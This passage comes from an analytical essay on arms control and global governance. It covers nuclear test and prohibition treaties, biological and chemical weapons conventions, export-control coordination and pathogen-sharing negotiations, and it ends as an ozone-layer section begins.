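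The treaty's most intrusive check, on-site inspection, will not be available until the treaty is in force. Members will then be able to send inspectors to a suspicious site if 30 of the 51 states on its executive council agree, so no single state can veto an inspection. For now they can only practise, as about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russians, did in Namibia in 2026. Inspections would be most useful for the smallest explosions, which seismic stations may miss. President Trump has accused Russia and China of secret testing, and both deny it. Without inspections, other states have no agreed way to settle the dispute.

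### Did the treaty stop the tests?

Since 1945 states have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, but fewer than twelve in the past three decades. The test ban treaty cannot be the only reason for this decline, because the Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, before the negotiations began. The United States had already carried out more than a thousand tests and had the best computers for simulating new ones, so a worldwide ban would preserve its lead.

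France offers stronger evidence of outside influence. When it resumed testing in the Pacific in 1995, it planned up to eight explosions but stopped after six, following protests and boycotts in many countries. It then supported a complete ban. French officials said they had the data they needed, and both that and the protests may explain why France stopped early. India and Pakistan, which had not signed the treaty, tested in 1998 and have not tested since.

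The test ban treaty has probably given states more reason not to resume testing, by turning their separate decisions to stop into a shared rule and by making tests harder to hide. It still constrains them so weakly that in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume. If either did, the other would probably follow, and the 170 or so parties that have never tested could do little beyond condemning them.

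### From Oslo to Vienna

The Conference on Disarmament has not produced a treaty since 1996. Its members need consensus even to adopt a programme of work. In 2009 they adopted one that included talks on a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs, but Pakistan, which has less of this material than India, then blocked the talks. Other members have blocked other subjects. The consensus rule lets states stop agreements they dislike, and members have also used it to prevent discussion of them.

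Several governments took a different approach and presented nuclear weapons as a humanitarian problem, which gave states without them a reason to speak about the consequences. Norway held the first of three conferences in Oslo in March 2013. Officials from 127 states attended, and the host concluded that no state or international body could cope with the immediate aftermath of a nuclear explosion. In February 2014, 146 states met in Nayarit, Mexico, where the Mexican chairman called for a legally binding agreement. The five recognised nuclear powers boycotted both meetings. The United States and Britain attended the third, in Vienna that December, along with 156 other states.

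At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria promised to work to "fill the legal gap" for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons. It issued the pledge in its own name, so nobody could block it, and then invited other states to join. Eventually 127 states did, which gave the campaign a list of supporters before anyone had to negotiate a text.

A UN working group met in Geneva in 2016 under General Assembly rules, which allow voting. Many participants expected it to adopt its report by consensus, but Australia, which relies on American nuclear protection, demanded a vote. The report passed by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions, and now contained a clear recommendation to start negotiations in 2017. In December the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold them.

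### The negotiations of 2017

Elayne Whyte, a Costa Rican diplomat, presided over the negotiations. In *The Power of the Powerless*, she credits a coalition led by Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa, as well as campaigners and survivors of nuclear explosions. More than 130 delegations and 200 civil society representatives took part.

Whyte wrote a draft only after delegates had discussed what the treaty should achieve, and she based it on the points on which they agreed. In many UN negotiations, delegations put disputed wording in square brackets and spend months defending it. Whyte believes that her method kept delegates from fixing their positions too early. It may well have helped, but the talks were also easier because the states with the strongest objections were absent. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, and it did so after pressure from its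 parliament.

On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands voted against because it considered the treaty incompatible with its NATO obligations, and Singapore abstained. Under a consensus rule, the Dutch could have blocked the treaty, as India had blocked the test ban in Geneva.

The treaty prohibits developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, as the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* explains. Members also may not host another state's weapons or help anyone with prohibited activities. A nuclear-armed state can disarm before joining, or join first and then destroy its weapons within ten years, a deadline the members set in 2022. The text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires the members to designate an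 authority to negotiate and verify the elimination of a nuclear programme. Critics consider the lack of detail on verification a serious omission, arguing that no government would give up its last warheads without knowing how others would check its rivals. Supporters reply that the details depend on which state disarms, and that nuclear-armed states could have helped write them.

### Pressure on allies

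In October 2016 the United States sent a paper to its NATO allies, urging them to vote against negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban rather than abstain, and to stay away if the talks went ahead. It warned that a ban could interfere with joint nuclear planning and with the movement of American forces through allied territory. Nearly all the allies followed this advice. This lobbying suggests that American officials expected the treaty to matter, at least inside the alliance.

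Norway hosted the Oslo conference but boycotted the negotiations four years later, and in 2018 its government concluded that joining the treaty would conflict with its position in NATO. But Norwegian policy had begun to change in late 2013, when a conservative government replaced a centre-left one, three years before the American paper. Allied pressure probably made the change harder to reverse.

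Sweden, which was not yet in NATO, voted for the treaty. In September 2017 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that James Mattis, the American defence secretary, had warned his Swedish counterpart that signing could damage military cooperation. A government inquiry advised against joining in 2019, partly because joining was likely to affect that cooperation and partly because it saw weaknesses in the treaty, and Sweden did not sign. The warning and the fear of Russia that had already made American cooperation valuable are both plausible causes. In Australia, where the governing Labor Party had committed itself to joining, the American embassy said in 2022 that the treaty would not allow the United States to continue its nuclear protection.

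Pressure cannot explain every refusal. Switzerland belongs to no military alliance and voted for the treaty, but its government has repeatedly declined to sign. Swiss officials argued in 2018 that the country might want the protection of a nuclear-armed partner in an extreme emergency.

The wealthy states that did join the prohibition treaty, among them Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, do not rely on anyone's nuclear weapons, so they risked less by joining. Some states with nuclear-armed allies have also joined, including the Philippines, which has a defence treaty with the United States, and Kazakhstan, which belongs to a Russian-led alliance.

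### The first review conference

The parties to the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa as president. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report, lists 75 parties and 26 further signatories. The president of the General Assembly called these 101 states a majority of the world's countries, but the treaty fully binds only the 75 parties. Membership had almost stopped growing, up from 73 parties in February 2025. At least 21 of the states that voted for the treaty in 2017 have neither signed nor joined it.

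Another 46 countries came as observers, according to the Associated Press report *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, carried by WPXI. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. Japan and every NATO member also stayed away, according to Jiji Press' *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*. Germany and Norway had observed the first two meetings of the parties, in 2022 and 2023, so NATO members were less involved with the treaty than before.

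The parties adopted a declaration that rejects "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*). They also called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control as they add artificial intelligence to command and warning systems. Their most practical decision was to create a UN-managed programme that will match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with offers of help from governments and other donors. They set up a committee to prepare the trust fund that many wanted, but did not establish the fund itself. They will meet again in November 2028.

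Six months earlier, NPT members had failed to agree on any of four drafts, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The prohibition treaty's members reached agreement in a week because they already shared a position on deterrence. A declaration that included Russia, the United States or their allies would have been more significant, but harder to write.

### What the ban has changed

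No government has dismantled a warhead because of the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. The world total of warheads fell by less than half a per cent during 2025. South Africa, the only member that built its own nuclear weapons, had dismantled them more than 25 years before the treaty existed.

The evidence that the treaty has affected what governments say is a little stronger. In June 2022 its members declared that any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons violates international law. That November the G20, which includes six nuclear-armed states, called such use or threats "inadmissible". Supporters of the treaty see a connection, but the war in Ukraine is a more obvious explanation, since Russian threats had alarmed many governments outside the treaty. Two years later, Russia still widened its stated conditions for using nuclear weapons.

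In January 2018 ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, announced that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. But Norway's state investment fund had begun excluding such companies in 2006, long before the treaty. Selling shares also puts little pressure on weapons programmes, because the companies' main customers are governments that can pay whatever the work costs.

The ban has kept disarmament on the agenda of several parliaments, and Ireland has used its position as a member to seek new research. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Ireland*, an Irish proposal in 2024 led the General Assembly to create a panel on the effects of nuclear war, with 136 votes in favour. Britain, France and Russia voted against it. The panel's study will be the first of its kind by the UN since 1989. It is less certain whether such debate reaches the public, since official criticism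 readily reduced support for the treaty in the American survey experiment.

Help for victims is the treaty's clearest practical result, but the treaty divides responsibility for it awkwardly. A member must assist victims and clean up contaminated land in its own territory. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out 456 tests, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested, therefore took on legal duties for damage that others caused, while the states responsible remained outside the treaty. Other members must cooperate, but the treaty does not fix how much each should pay, and the new programme will depend on voluntary offers.

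Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), claimed that the conference had already influenced two nuclear-armed states. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans, and French legislators had voted to expand compensation, which ICAN publicised during the meeting. But veterans and Pacific islanders had campaigned for decades, and France has had a compensation law since 2010, so the timing alone is weak evidence for her claim.

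### Stigma, or a promise by those with nothing to give up

Whyte argues that the treaty stigmatises nuclear weapons by declaring them incompatible with humanitarian law, whatever the nuclear-armed states think of it. On this view, the treaty is aimed first at the voters, banks and allies whose cooperation those states need. For example, if a NATO member refused to host American bombs, the alliance would have to change its plans even though the United States had not signed the treaty.

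Critics reply that the treaty binds only states that had already given up nuclear weapons, mostly under the NPT. The treaty is shallow for nearly all its members. Ireland's obligations, for example, hardly changed when it joined. Membership would require much more of the states that have stayed out, such as Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, which are widely understood to host American bombs.

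Some critics also think the stigma could do harm, because campaigners can put pressure on the elected governments of Britain and France but not on North Korea. If that pressure worked, the democracies might disarm first. So far, neither Britain nor France has moved towards joining the treaty. Another early fear was that states would abandon the NPT for the new treaty. None has done so, and Ireland describes the two as complementary.

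The membership has passed the one-third mark at which some scholars expect a norm to spread rapidly, but it is growing more slowly than before and has not reached the critical states. Supporters can fairly say that nine years is a short time to discredit a weapon that governments have relied on for eighty, but they need to say what result would count against them. The most useful early sign would be a host country or a nuclear-protected ally joining and changing its military arrangements. More members with no connection to nuclear weapons would be much weaker evidence.

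### Taking the nuclear powers to court

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France in the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States had given up such tests under a 1963 treaty that France had refused to join. In June 1973 the court asked France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries. France rejected the court's authority, did not appear, and continued testing that summer and the next. New Zealand sent a frigate carrying a cabinet minister to the test area in protest.

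In 1974 French leaders announced that future tests would take place underground. In December the court ruled by nine votes to six that these statements legally bound France, so there was nothing left to decide, and it never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful. Australia and New Zealand had obtained what they most wanted, an end to atmospheric tests, and the case helped by turning a political announcement into a legal obligation. But France had been preparing underground tests for some time, and protests across the Pacific had also made it harder to continue testing in the atmosphere. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand asked the court to reopen the case and lost, because the earlier judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

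In a 1996 advisory opinion requested by the General Assembly, the judges found that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but they could not decide whether it would be unlawful in an extreme case where a state's survival was at stake. They agreed unanimously that states have a duty to pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations.

The Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, tried to enforce that duty in 2014 by filing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, and the other six did not consent. In 2016 the court dismissed the three remaining cases without deciding whether anyone had broken the duty. It reasoned that the Marshall Islands had not made its complaint clear enough beforehand for a legal dispute to exist. The judges split eight to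 eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

A complainant could have solved that problem by sending Britain a clear letter and suing again. Britain prevented this in February 2017 by changing the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction. Those terms now exclude cases about nuclear disarmament unless the other four recognised nuclear powers also consent.

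## Biological and chemical weapons and the sharing of pathogens

Most states that had biological or chemical weapons joined treaties that require members to give them up, whereas the nuclear powers have kept their weapons despite other states' votes and arguments in court. Nearly every country belongs to both treaties, but only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
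|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members | Nearly 190 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | Four | About 500 |
| Routine inspections | None | Weapons sites and chemical plants |
| Special limits on trade with outsiders | None | Yes, for listed chemicals |
| Decisions | By consensus in practice | By vote if consensus fails |

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention both have wide membership but different records, which suggests that wide membership isn't enough to make a ban work. The comparison is imperfect, because a biological weapons programme is easier to hide than a chemical one. It can use ordinary laboratory equipment and doesn't need a large stockpile, since germs multiply.

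### A ban without inspectors

In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating a ban on biological weapons separately from the slower talks on chemical weapons. The idea became practical in November 1969, when President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme. His advisers thought these weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons and might give others a cheap means of mass killing. The United States and the Soviet Union then agreed on most of the treaty's text between themselves.

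The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether a flask of anthrax is legal can therefore depend on whether its owner intends to use it for vaccines or weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

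The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that hid much of the work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and other governments had no right to send inspectors.

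More than a hundred states belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention by the late 1980s, but the Soviet biological weapons programme came to light mainly through defectors. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. The Soviet case isn't evidence against broad participation itself, because a treaty between only the United States and the Soviet Union, without inspectors, would have failed in the same way.

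Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the Biological Weapons Convention's meetings for two decades, views the treaty more favourably. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he gives it a major part of the credit for the fact that biological weapons never spread as widely as many people had feared. This is plausible but hard to test, because generals also disliked weapons that act slowly and may infect their own troops. Many members therefore probably gave up little by joining.

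### The protocol that the United States rejected

The Soviet and Iraqi programmes persuaded many members that the treaty needed a system for checking compliance. In 1991 the United States blocked negotiations on such a system because it believed no international body could verify the ban. The Clinton administration had similar doubts but thought more openness could still deter cheating. In 1994 the members created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate, by consensus, a supplementary treaty known as a protocol. Talks began in 1995.

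In March 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, issued a complete compromise text. Members would declare relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would visit some of them, and members could request investigations of suspected violations. States that declared more facilities would be more likely to receive a visit. But Tóth limited how many visits each state could receive and exempted many large drug companies for at least the first few years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed*.

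By 24 July some fifty countries, nearly all the regular participants, had accepted his text as a basis for finishing the talks, according to *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen, 2001). The next day the United States rejected both the text and the idea of a binding protocol. The head of its delegation, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put military and commercial secrets at risk (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

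The other negotiators could have continued without the United States but decided not to. Many told Rissanen and others in private that a protocol would mean little without the country with the largest biotechnology industry. Some also expected China and Russia to stay out if the United States did, which would leave the willing states to inspect only one another.

Guthrie blames the consensus rule for ending the talks. In CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), he recalls that several delegations wanted to continue. Rissanen's evidence suggests that the rule mattered less than Guthrie thinks. Without it, a majority could have voted to keep negotiating but could not have forced American laboratories to admit inspectors.

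Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have failed even if the United States had stayed. Russia wanted the protocol to set how much of each germ a facility could hold without suspicion, which could have protected small weapons laboratories. It also wanted to exclude evidence from defectors. A Canadian delegate sarcastically asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it misunderstood the wording.

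Developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement wanted help with biotechnology. They proposed cutting the number of random inspections whenever requests for technical-assistance visits exceeded the planned number. Enough requests would have eliminated random inspections for that year. Ward traces these disputes to the 1994 mandate, which could win consensus only by including every group's aims. If he is right, including everyone expanded a negotiation about inspections to cover trade and aid.

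Ward writes from a firmly Western perspective, and the American rejection made his prediction impossible to test. Rissanen reports that a few diplomats suspected other delegations of endorsing Tóth's text only to score "cheap points" before the Americans rejected it, which gives Ward some support. But Rissanen also describes Iran and Cuba becoming more willing to work on the text that week, so an agreement may have been closer than Ward allows.

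### A working group that needs everyone's consent

For two decades after 2001, members mostly held discussions in which they could neither vote nor make binding agreements, as the Acronym Institute complained early on. In December 2022 they created a working group to recommend stronger measures, including possible legally binding ones, and verification returned to the agenda after 21 years. The group also had to design two new bodies, one to assess scientific developments and one to arrange help for poorer members.

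Two years later delegates were close to agreeing on both bodies, which the group's Brazilian chairman, Frederico Meyer, hoped would start work in 2025. Then Russia objected during late consultations on 12 December 2024. CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024) describes this as a dispute over how to read the 2022 decisions. Russia read them as requiring the group to finish its entire agenda before members could set up either body. The Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference disagreed, but the consultations ended.

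Shortly afterwards, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) described efforts to strengthen the treaty as a chance to unite countries around a "pragmatic, non-discriminatory and future-oriented agenda". It also said Russia supported more cooperation with developing countries. Yet Russia's objection had delayed the body meant to organise that cooperation, and Meyer had angrily told delegates that developing countries would suffer most.

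The treaty's general rules allow voting, but members have never used them, and the working group's own mandate requires consensus. CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) explains that most governments are reluctant to vote because they might be in the minority next time. Russia's objections to how observers take part have also left the treaty's annual meetings doing little more than scheduling.

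The working group's ninth session, in August 2026, produced only a brief procedural report. By then delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft final report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group was further from success than this figure suggests, because every agreed paragraph is provisional until members accept the whole report. The hardest questions were also still open, including whether exporting states may refuse to sell biological materials and equipment, which is the main example in NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

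Russia and Iran had raised most of the objections in recent sessions, but in August the United States also refused to agree that non-members, such as the European Union, could pay into a proposed trust fund. The group had only five negotiating days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. The Italian diplomat, Leonardo Bencini, warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

Wide participation helped with the drafting. Donors including Canada, Kazakhstan and the Philippines paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend. Every delegation accepted the wording that Peru's delegate found for voluntary declarations, although Iran and the United States had both asked for more time. India and Norway worked together on trade restrictions. However, the improved text may never take effect, and none of these delegates could make Russia, Iran or the United States accept it.

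### How Australia helped finish the chemical treaty

The chemical weapons talks in Geneva also operated by consensus, and by early 1992 negotiators had a long draft full of disputed passages and alternative wordings. That March, Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, presented a complete text that proposed a compromise on each dispute. Australian diplomats had consulted many governments beforehand. The German chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, then produced a similar full text of his own, and the conference agreed on the treaty in September.

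To prepare industry for a ban, Australia had also hosted a conference in Canberra in 1989, where chemical companies from many countries discussed how the ban would affect them. Their cooperation mattered because inspectors would have to enter private factories that made chemicals that had ordinary uses but could also be ingredients of weapons.

But the great powers had already settled some of the hardest questions. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. In May 1991 President Bush dropped an American demand to keep a small stockpile until every capable country had joined the treaty. Australia therefore deserves credit for breaking a drafting deadlock, but not for persuading the main possessors to disarm. Von Wagner might have found a similar compromise without the Australian text, though probably later.

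### Inspections, trade limits and destruction

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their weapons and relevant factories. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch weapons being destroyed and visit industrial plants. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop such an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member has ever demanded one, partly because governments fear that finding nothing would embarrass them.

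The treaty also penalizes states that stay outside it. Members may not trade the most dangerous chemicals with non-members, and since 2000 the ban has also covered a second list of chemicals with more commercial uses. American chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it took effect. Trade was not the only reason, since President Clinton already supported the treaty, but the threat of lost exports gave a powerful industry a motive to lobby for arms control. This is one of the best examples of access to many states' markets influencing a country that possessed chemical weapons.

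Eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, more than a decade after the treaty's final deadline. Some of this destruction would probably have happened without the treaty, because Congress had ordered the destruction of old American weapons in 1985. India is better evidence that the treaty changed behaviour. It had denied having chemical weapons, then declared a stockpile after joining and destroyed it under inspection.

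Russia had the largest stockpile of chemical weapons and little money in the 1990s. The United States, Germany, Britain, Canada and smaller donors, including Norway and Switzerland, helped pay for its destruction plants. Their money and the OPCW's inspectors probably made destruction faster and easier to trust, though Russia had decided to give up the weapons before most of the aid arrived.

### Syria

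Syria stayed outside the convention until 2013 and built up a large arsenal. That August, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan under which Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the most dangerous ones out of the country, and the United States, Finland, Germany and Britain helped destroy them. The United States and Russia needed an existing organisation and several smaller states to carry out their plan.

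Inspectors could confirm the destruction of the chemical weapons that Syria had declared, but they could not find everything it had hidden. Syrian forces began using chlorine as a weapon in 2014 and used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN and OPCW investigation that had identified the Syrian government as responsible for chemical attacks.

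The OPCW's members could get around that veto because they can decide by a two-thirds vote. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible for attacks in Syria, despite Russian opposition. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15. Russia could have blocked both decisions under the consensus rule that governs the biological weapons talks.

The votes established who was responsible, but they came after most of the known attacks and could not force the Syrian government to reveal its remaining weapons. Inspectors gained much better access only after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024. In October 2026 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told a conference in London that the progress since then showed multilateralism working, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle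 Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*. At the same conference, a British official called chemical disarmament one of the great successes of arms control and accused Russia of continuing to use chemical weapons. Both claims can be true, because destroying declared stockpiles doesn't stop a determined government from keeping or making other weapons.

TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026) gives the Chemical Weapons Convention's membership as 193. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. Adding members would help mainly if North Korea joined, since many governments believe it has a large chemical arsenal.

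### The Australia Group

Australia had started a much smaller arrangement seven years before it presented its treaty text. In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had made them partly with chemicals and equipment from Western companies. Several governments tightened their export controls, but their lists of controlled goods differed, so a buyer that one country refused could try another. In June 1985 Australia brought fifteen countries together in Brussels to coordinate their controls. The arrangement, known as the Australia Group, now has 42 countries and the European Union as members.

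The group works by consensus and has no treaty. Its members agree on common lists of chemicals, germs, toxins and equipment such as fermenters, and each government issues export licences under its own law. If a government refuses a sale because it suspects a weapons programme, it tells the others, which have promised not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting it. Exporters also need a licence for unlisted goods if they know, or their government warns them, that the buyer may want the goods for weapons.

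Sharing refusals can make it harder for a dangerous buyer to find a seller. Suppose a buyer can approach ten suppliers, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of recognising the danger and refusing. Without coordination, the buyer has an 89 per cent chance of finding a seller. If all the suppliers respect the first refusal, the buyer succeeds only if the first supplier approves the sale, and the chance of that is 20 per cent. But one capable supplier outside the group can undo most of this gain.

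Evidence of the Australia Group's effect comes mainly from individual cases. Export controls made it harder for Iraq to buy ingredients for chemical weapons and pushed it to develop its own supplies. Yet Iraq still killed thousands of Kurds with chemical weapons at Halabja in March 1988, nearly three years after the group first met. Governments keep most export refusals confidential, so researchers cannot count the blocked sales or find out whether the buyers went elsewhere. The group has probably delayed some weapons programmes and made them more expensive, but nobody has shown how many it stopped.

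Excluded states have a legal objection as well as a practical one. The Biological Weapons Convention promises its members the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Yet a rich competitor may refuse to sell a developing country a fermenter for making vaccines, under rules the developing country had no part in writing and with no way to appeal. In 1992 Australia promised on behalf of the Australia Group that members would review their controls, with the aim of removing them for countries that fully complied with the Chemical Weapons Convention. This reassured some developing countries, but the controls remained and were still resented.

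During the protocol talks, Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an attempt to replace the Australia Group with rules that would bind everyone. As Ward describes their proposal, a buyer's written assurance of peaceful use would normally be enough for a licence. A majority of a panel of independent experts could overturn a refusal, and members would have to abolish the group. Ward objects that an exporting government would have to either approve a suspicious sale or reveal its intelligence sources to the panel.

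His objection is persuasive when a buyer may have a weapons programme, and it is a good reason to keep some decisions within a small group. It is less persuasive when an honest buyer never learns why a government refused its order. India joined the Australia Group in 2018 after earlier demanding its abolition, which suggests that some of the opposition was to being excluded, more than to export controls themselves. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group reached agreement faster than a worldwide conference could have, but the anger it caused made the worldwide talks harder.

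### Indonesia withholds its viruses

To prevent a pandemic, wealthy countries often need pathogen samples from poorer ones, where new diseases may appear first. Starting in 1952, national laboratories sent influenza samples to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). Scientists in the network tracked how the viruses were changing and passed suitable strains to vaccine companies, which paid nothing for them. The countries that sent the samples had no special claim on the vaccines.

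By the end of 2006, more people had died of H5N1 bird flu in Indonesia than in any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus, which Indonesia would have to buy at a commercial price if it could get any. Indonesia stopped sharing its H5N1 samples around the start of 2007, and Supari argued that viruses belonged to the country where they were found, as the 1992 biodiversity convention provides for other genetic resources.

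The refusal led WHO's members to agree in May 2007 to begin work on new rules, which wealthy countries had shown little interest in before. The work took four more years. During that time, poorer countries gained another argument from the 2009 swine flu pandemic, because rich governments had reserved most of the early vaccine in advance.

WHO enforces the resulting Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, which is not a treaty, through contracts with the laboratories and companies that want samples. Vaccine makers choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10 per cent of their output during a pandemic or reserving that share at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay about $28 million a year, half its running costs, and WHO spends most of the money on preparing poorer countries for a pandemic.

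Indonesia exercised power by Dahl's test, since companies now promise things they had not offered before. The framework is fairer than the arrangement it replaced, at least in its written terms. Its effect on safety is less certain. The money has improved laboratories and surveillance, but for several years scientists abroad had few current samples to check whether the Indonesian virus was becoming more contagious. The refusal did little harm because no H5N1 pandemic occurred, but Indonesia could not have known that in advance.

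The promise of vaccines has not yet been tested, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011. Keeping it depends on governments as well as companies. In 2021 India restricted exports of Covid-19 vaccines during a severe outbreak, which delayed deliveries to many poorer countries. A government could also restrict exports of doses that a manufacturer had promised to WHO.

### The Pandemic Agreement's unfinished annex

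Covid-19 led developing countries to seek a similar bargain for other diseases. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Under its Article 12, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they make them during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that and offer the rest to WHO at affordable prices. In return, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens.

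The members could not agree on the details, so they left them to an annex on access and benefits. Suerie Moon, a global health scholar in Geneva, described the agreement as in "continued limbo" in KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). Governments cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, although KBIA's headline says it is signed. Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026) adds that they cannot begin considering ratification until the annex is adopted.

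Wealthier countries want scientists everywhere to get genetic data quickly and with few conditions. Their best example is January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus and vaccine developers began work almost at once. But the open data did not get poorer countries early vaccines, and many of them want companies to be able to use such data only after signing a contract to share their products.

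In July 2026 the African states and the European Union each proposed a system for sharing pathogens. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, finds that they agree on a network of laboratories, the use of existing databases and binding contracts. They disagree about who holds the data, who may see it and when a company's duty to share benefits begins. Under the African proposal, states or regions would keep control of their samples and data, and manufacturers would need separate agreements with them and with WHO, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*. Indonesia, which now speaks for a wider alliance called the Equity Group, said in November that countries did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

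Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. In September, delegates disagreed about whether the annex should cover influenza, which already has its own framework. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some saw no reason to rush, given how much was at stake. The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November.

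Countries making these demands have real leverage, but it may not last long in an outbreak. Indonesia could withhold its viruses because they were circulating mainly within its borders. A contagious new disease soon reaches countries that will publish its genome freely, as Covid-19 did within weeks. Companies can now design some vaccines from genetic data alone, so a country gains less by withholding physical samples. Poorer countries therefore have good reason to insist on terms before the next pandemic, while they can still bargain together.

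A good annex could improve safety as well as fairness. Governments that expect a share of the vaccines have more reason to report an outbreak, even though reporting often reduces their trade and tourism. But a system that makes scientists wait for several contracts could slow the first response and leave everyone worse off, including the countries it was meant to protect. So far, the pressure has produced a promise to share vaccines and prolonged the negotiations. The United States, home to many of the world's largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026, so even a finished annex would depend on whether American companies chose to sign its contracts.

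## Ozone protection and solar geoengineering

Rich and poor countries also disagreed over who should pay to protect the ozone layer, but they settled this within three years, and every UN member eventually joined the treaty. They have agreed on very little about solar geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight.

### How CFCs damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are man-made gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They do not burn, they are barely toxic, and almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They therefore last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

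Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

These reactions leave the chlorine atom unchanged, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this theory in 1974. In IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, Molina recalls that they also took it to policymakers and the news media because they saw no other way to get society to act. CFCs from any country spread worldwide, so no government could protect the ozone above its own territory by acting alone.

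### The Toronto Group

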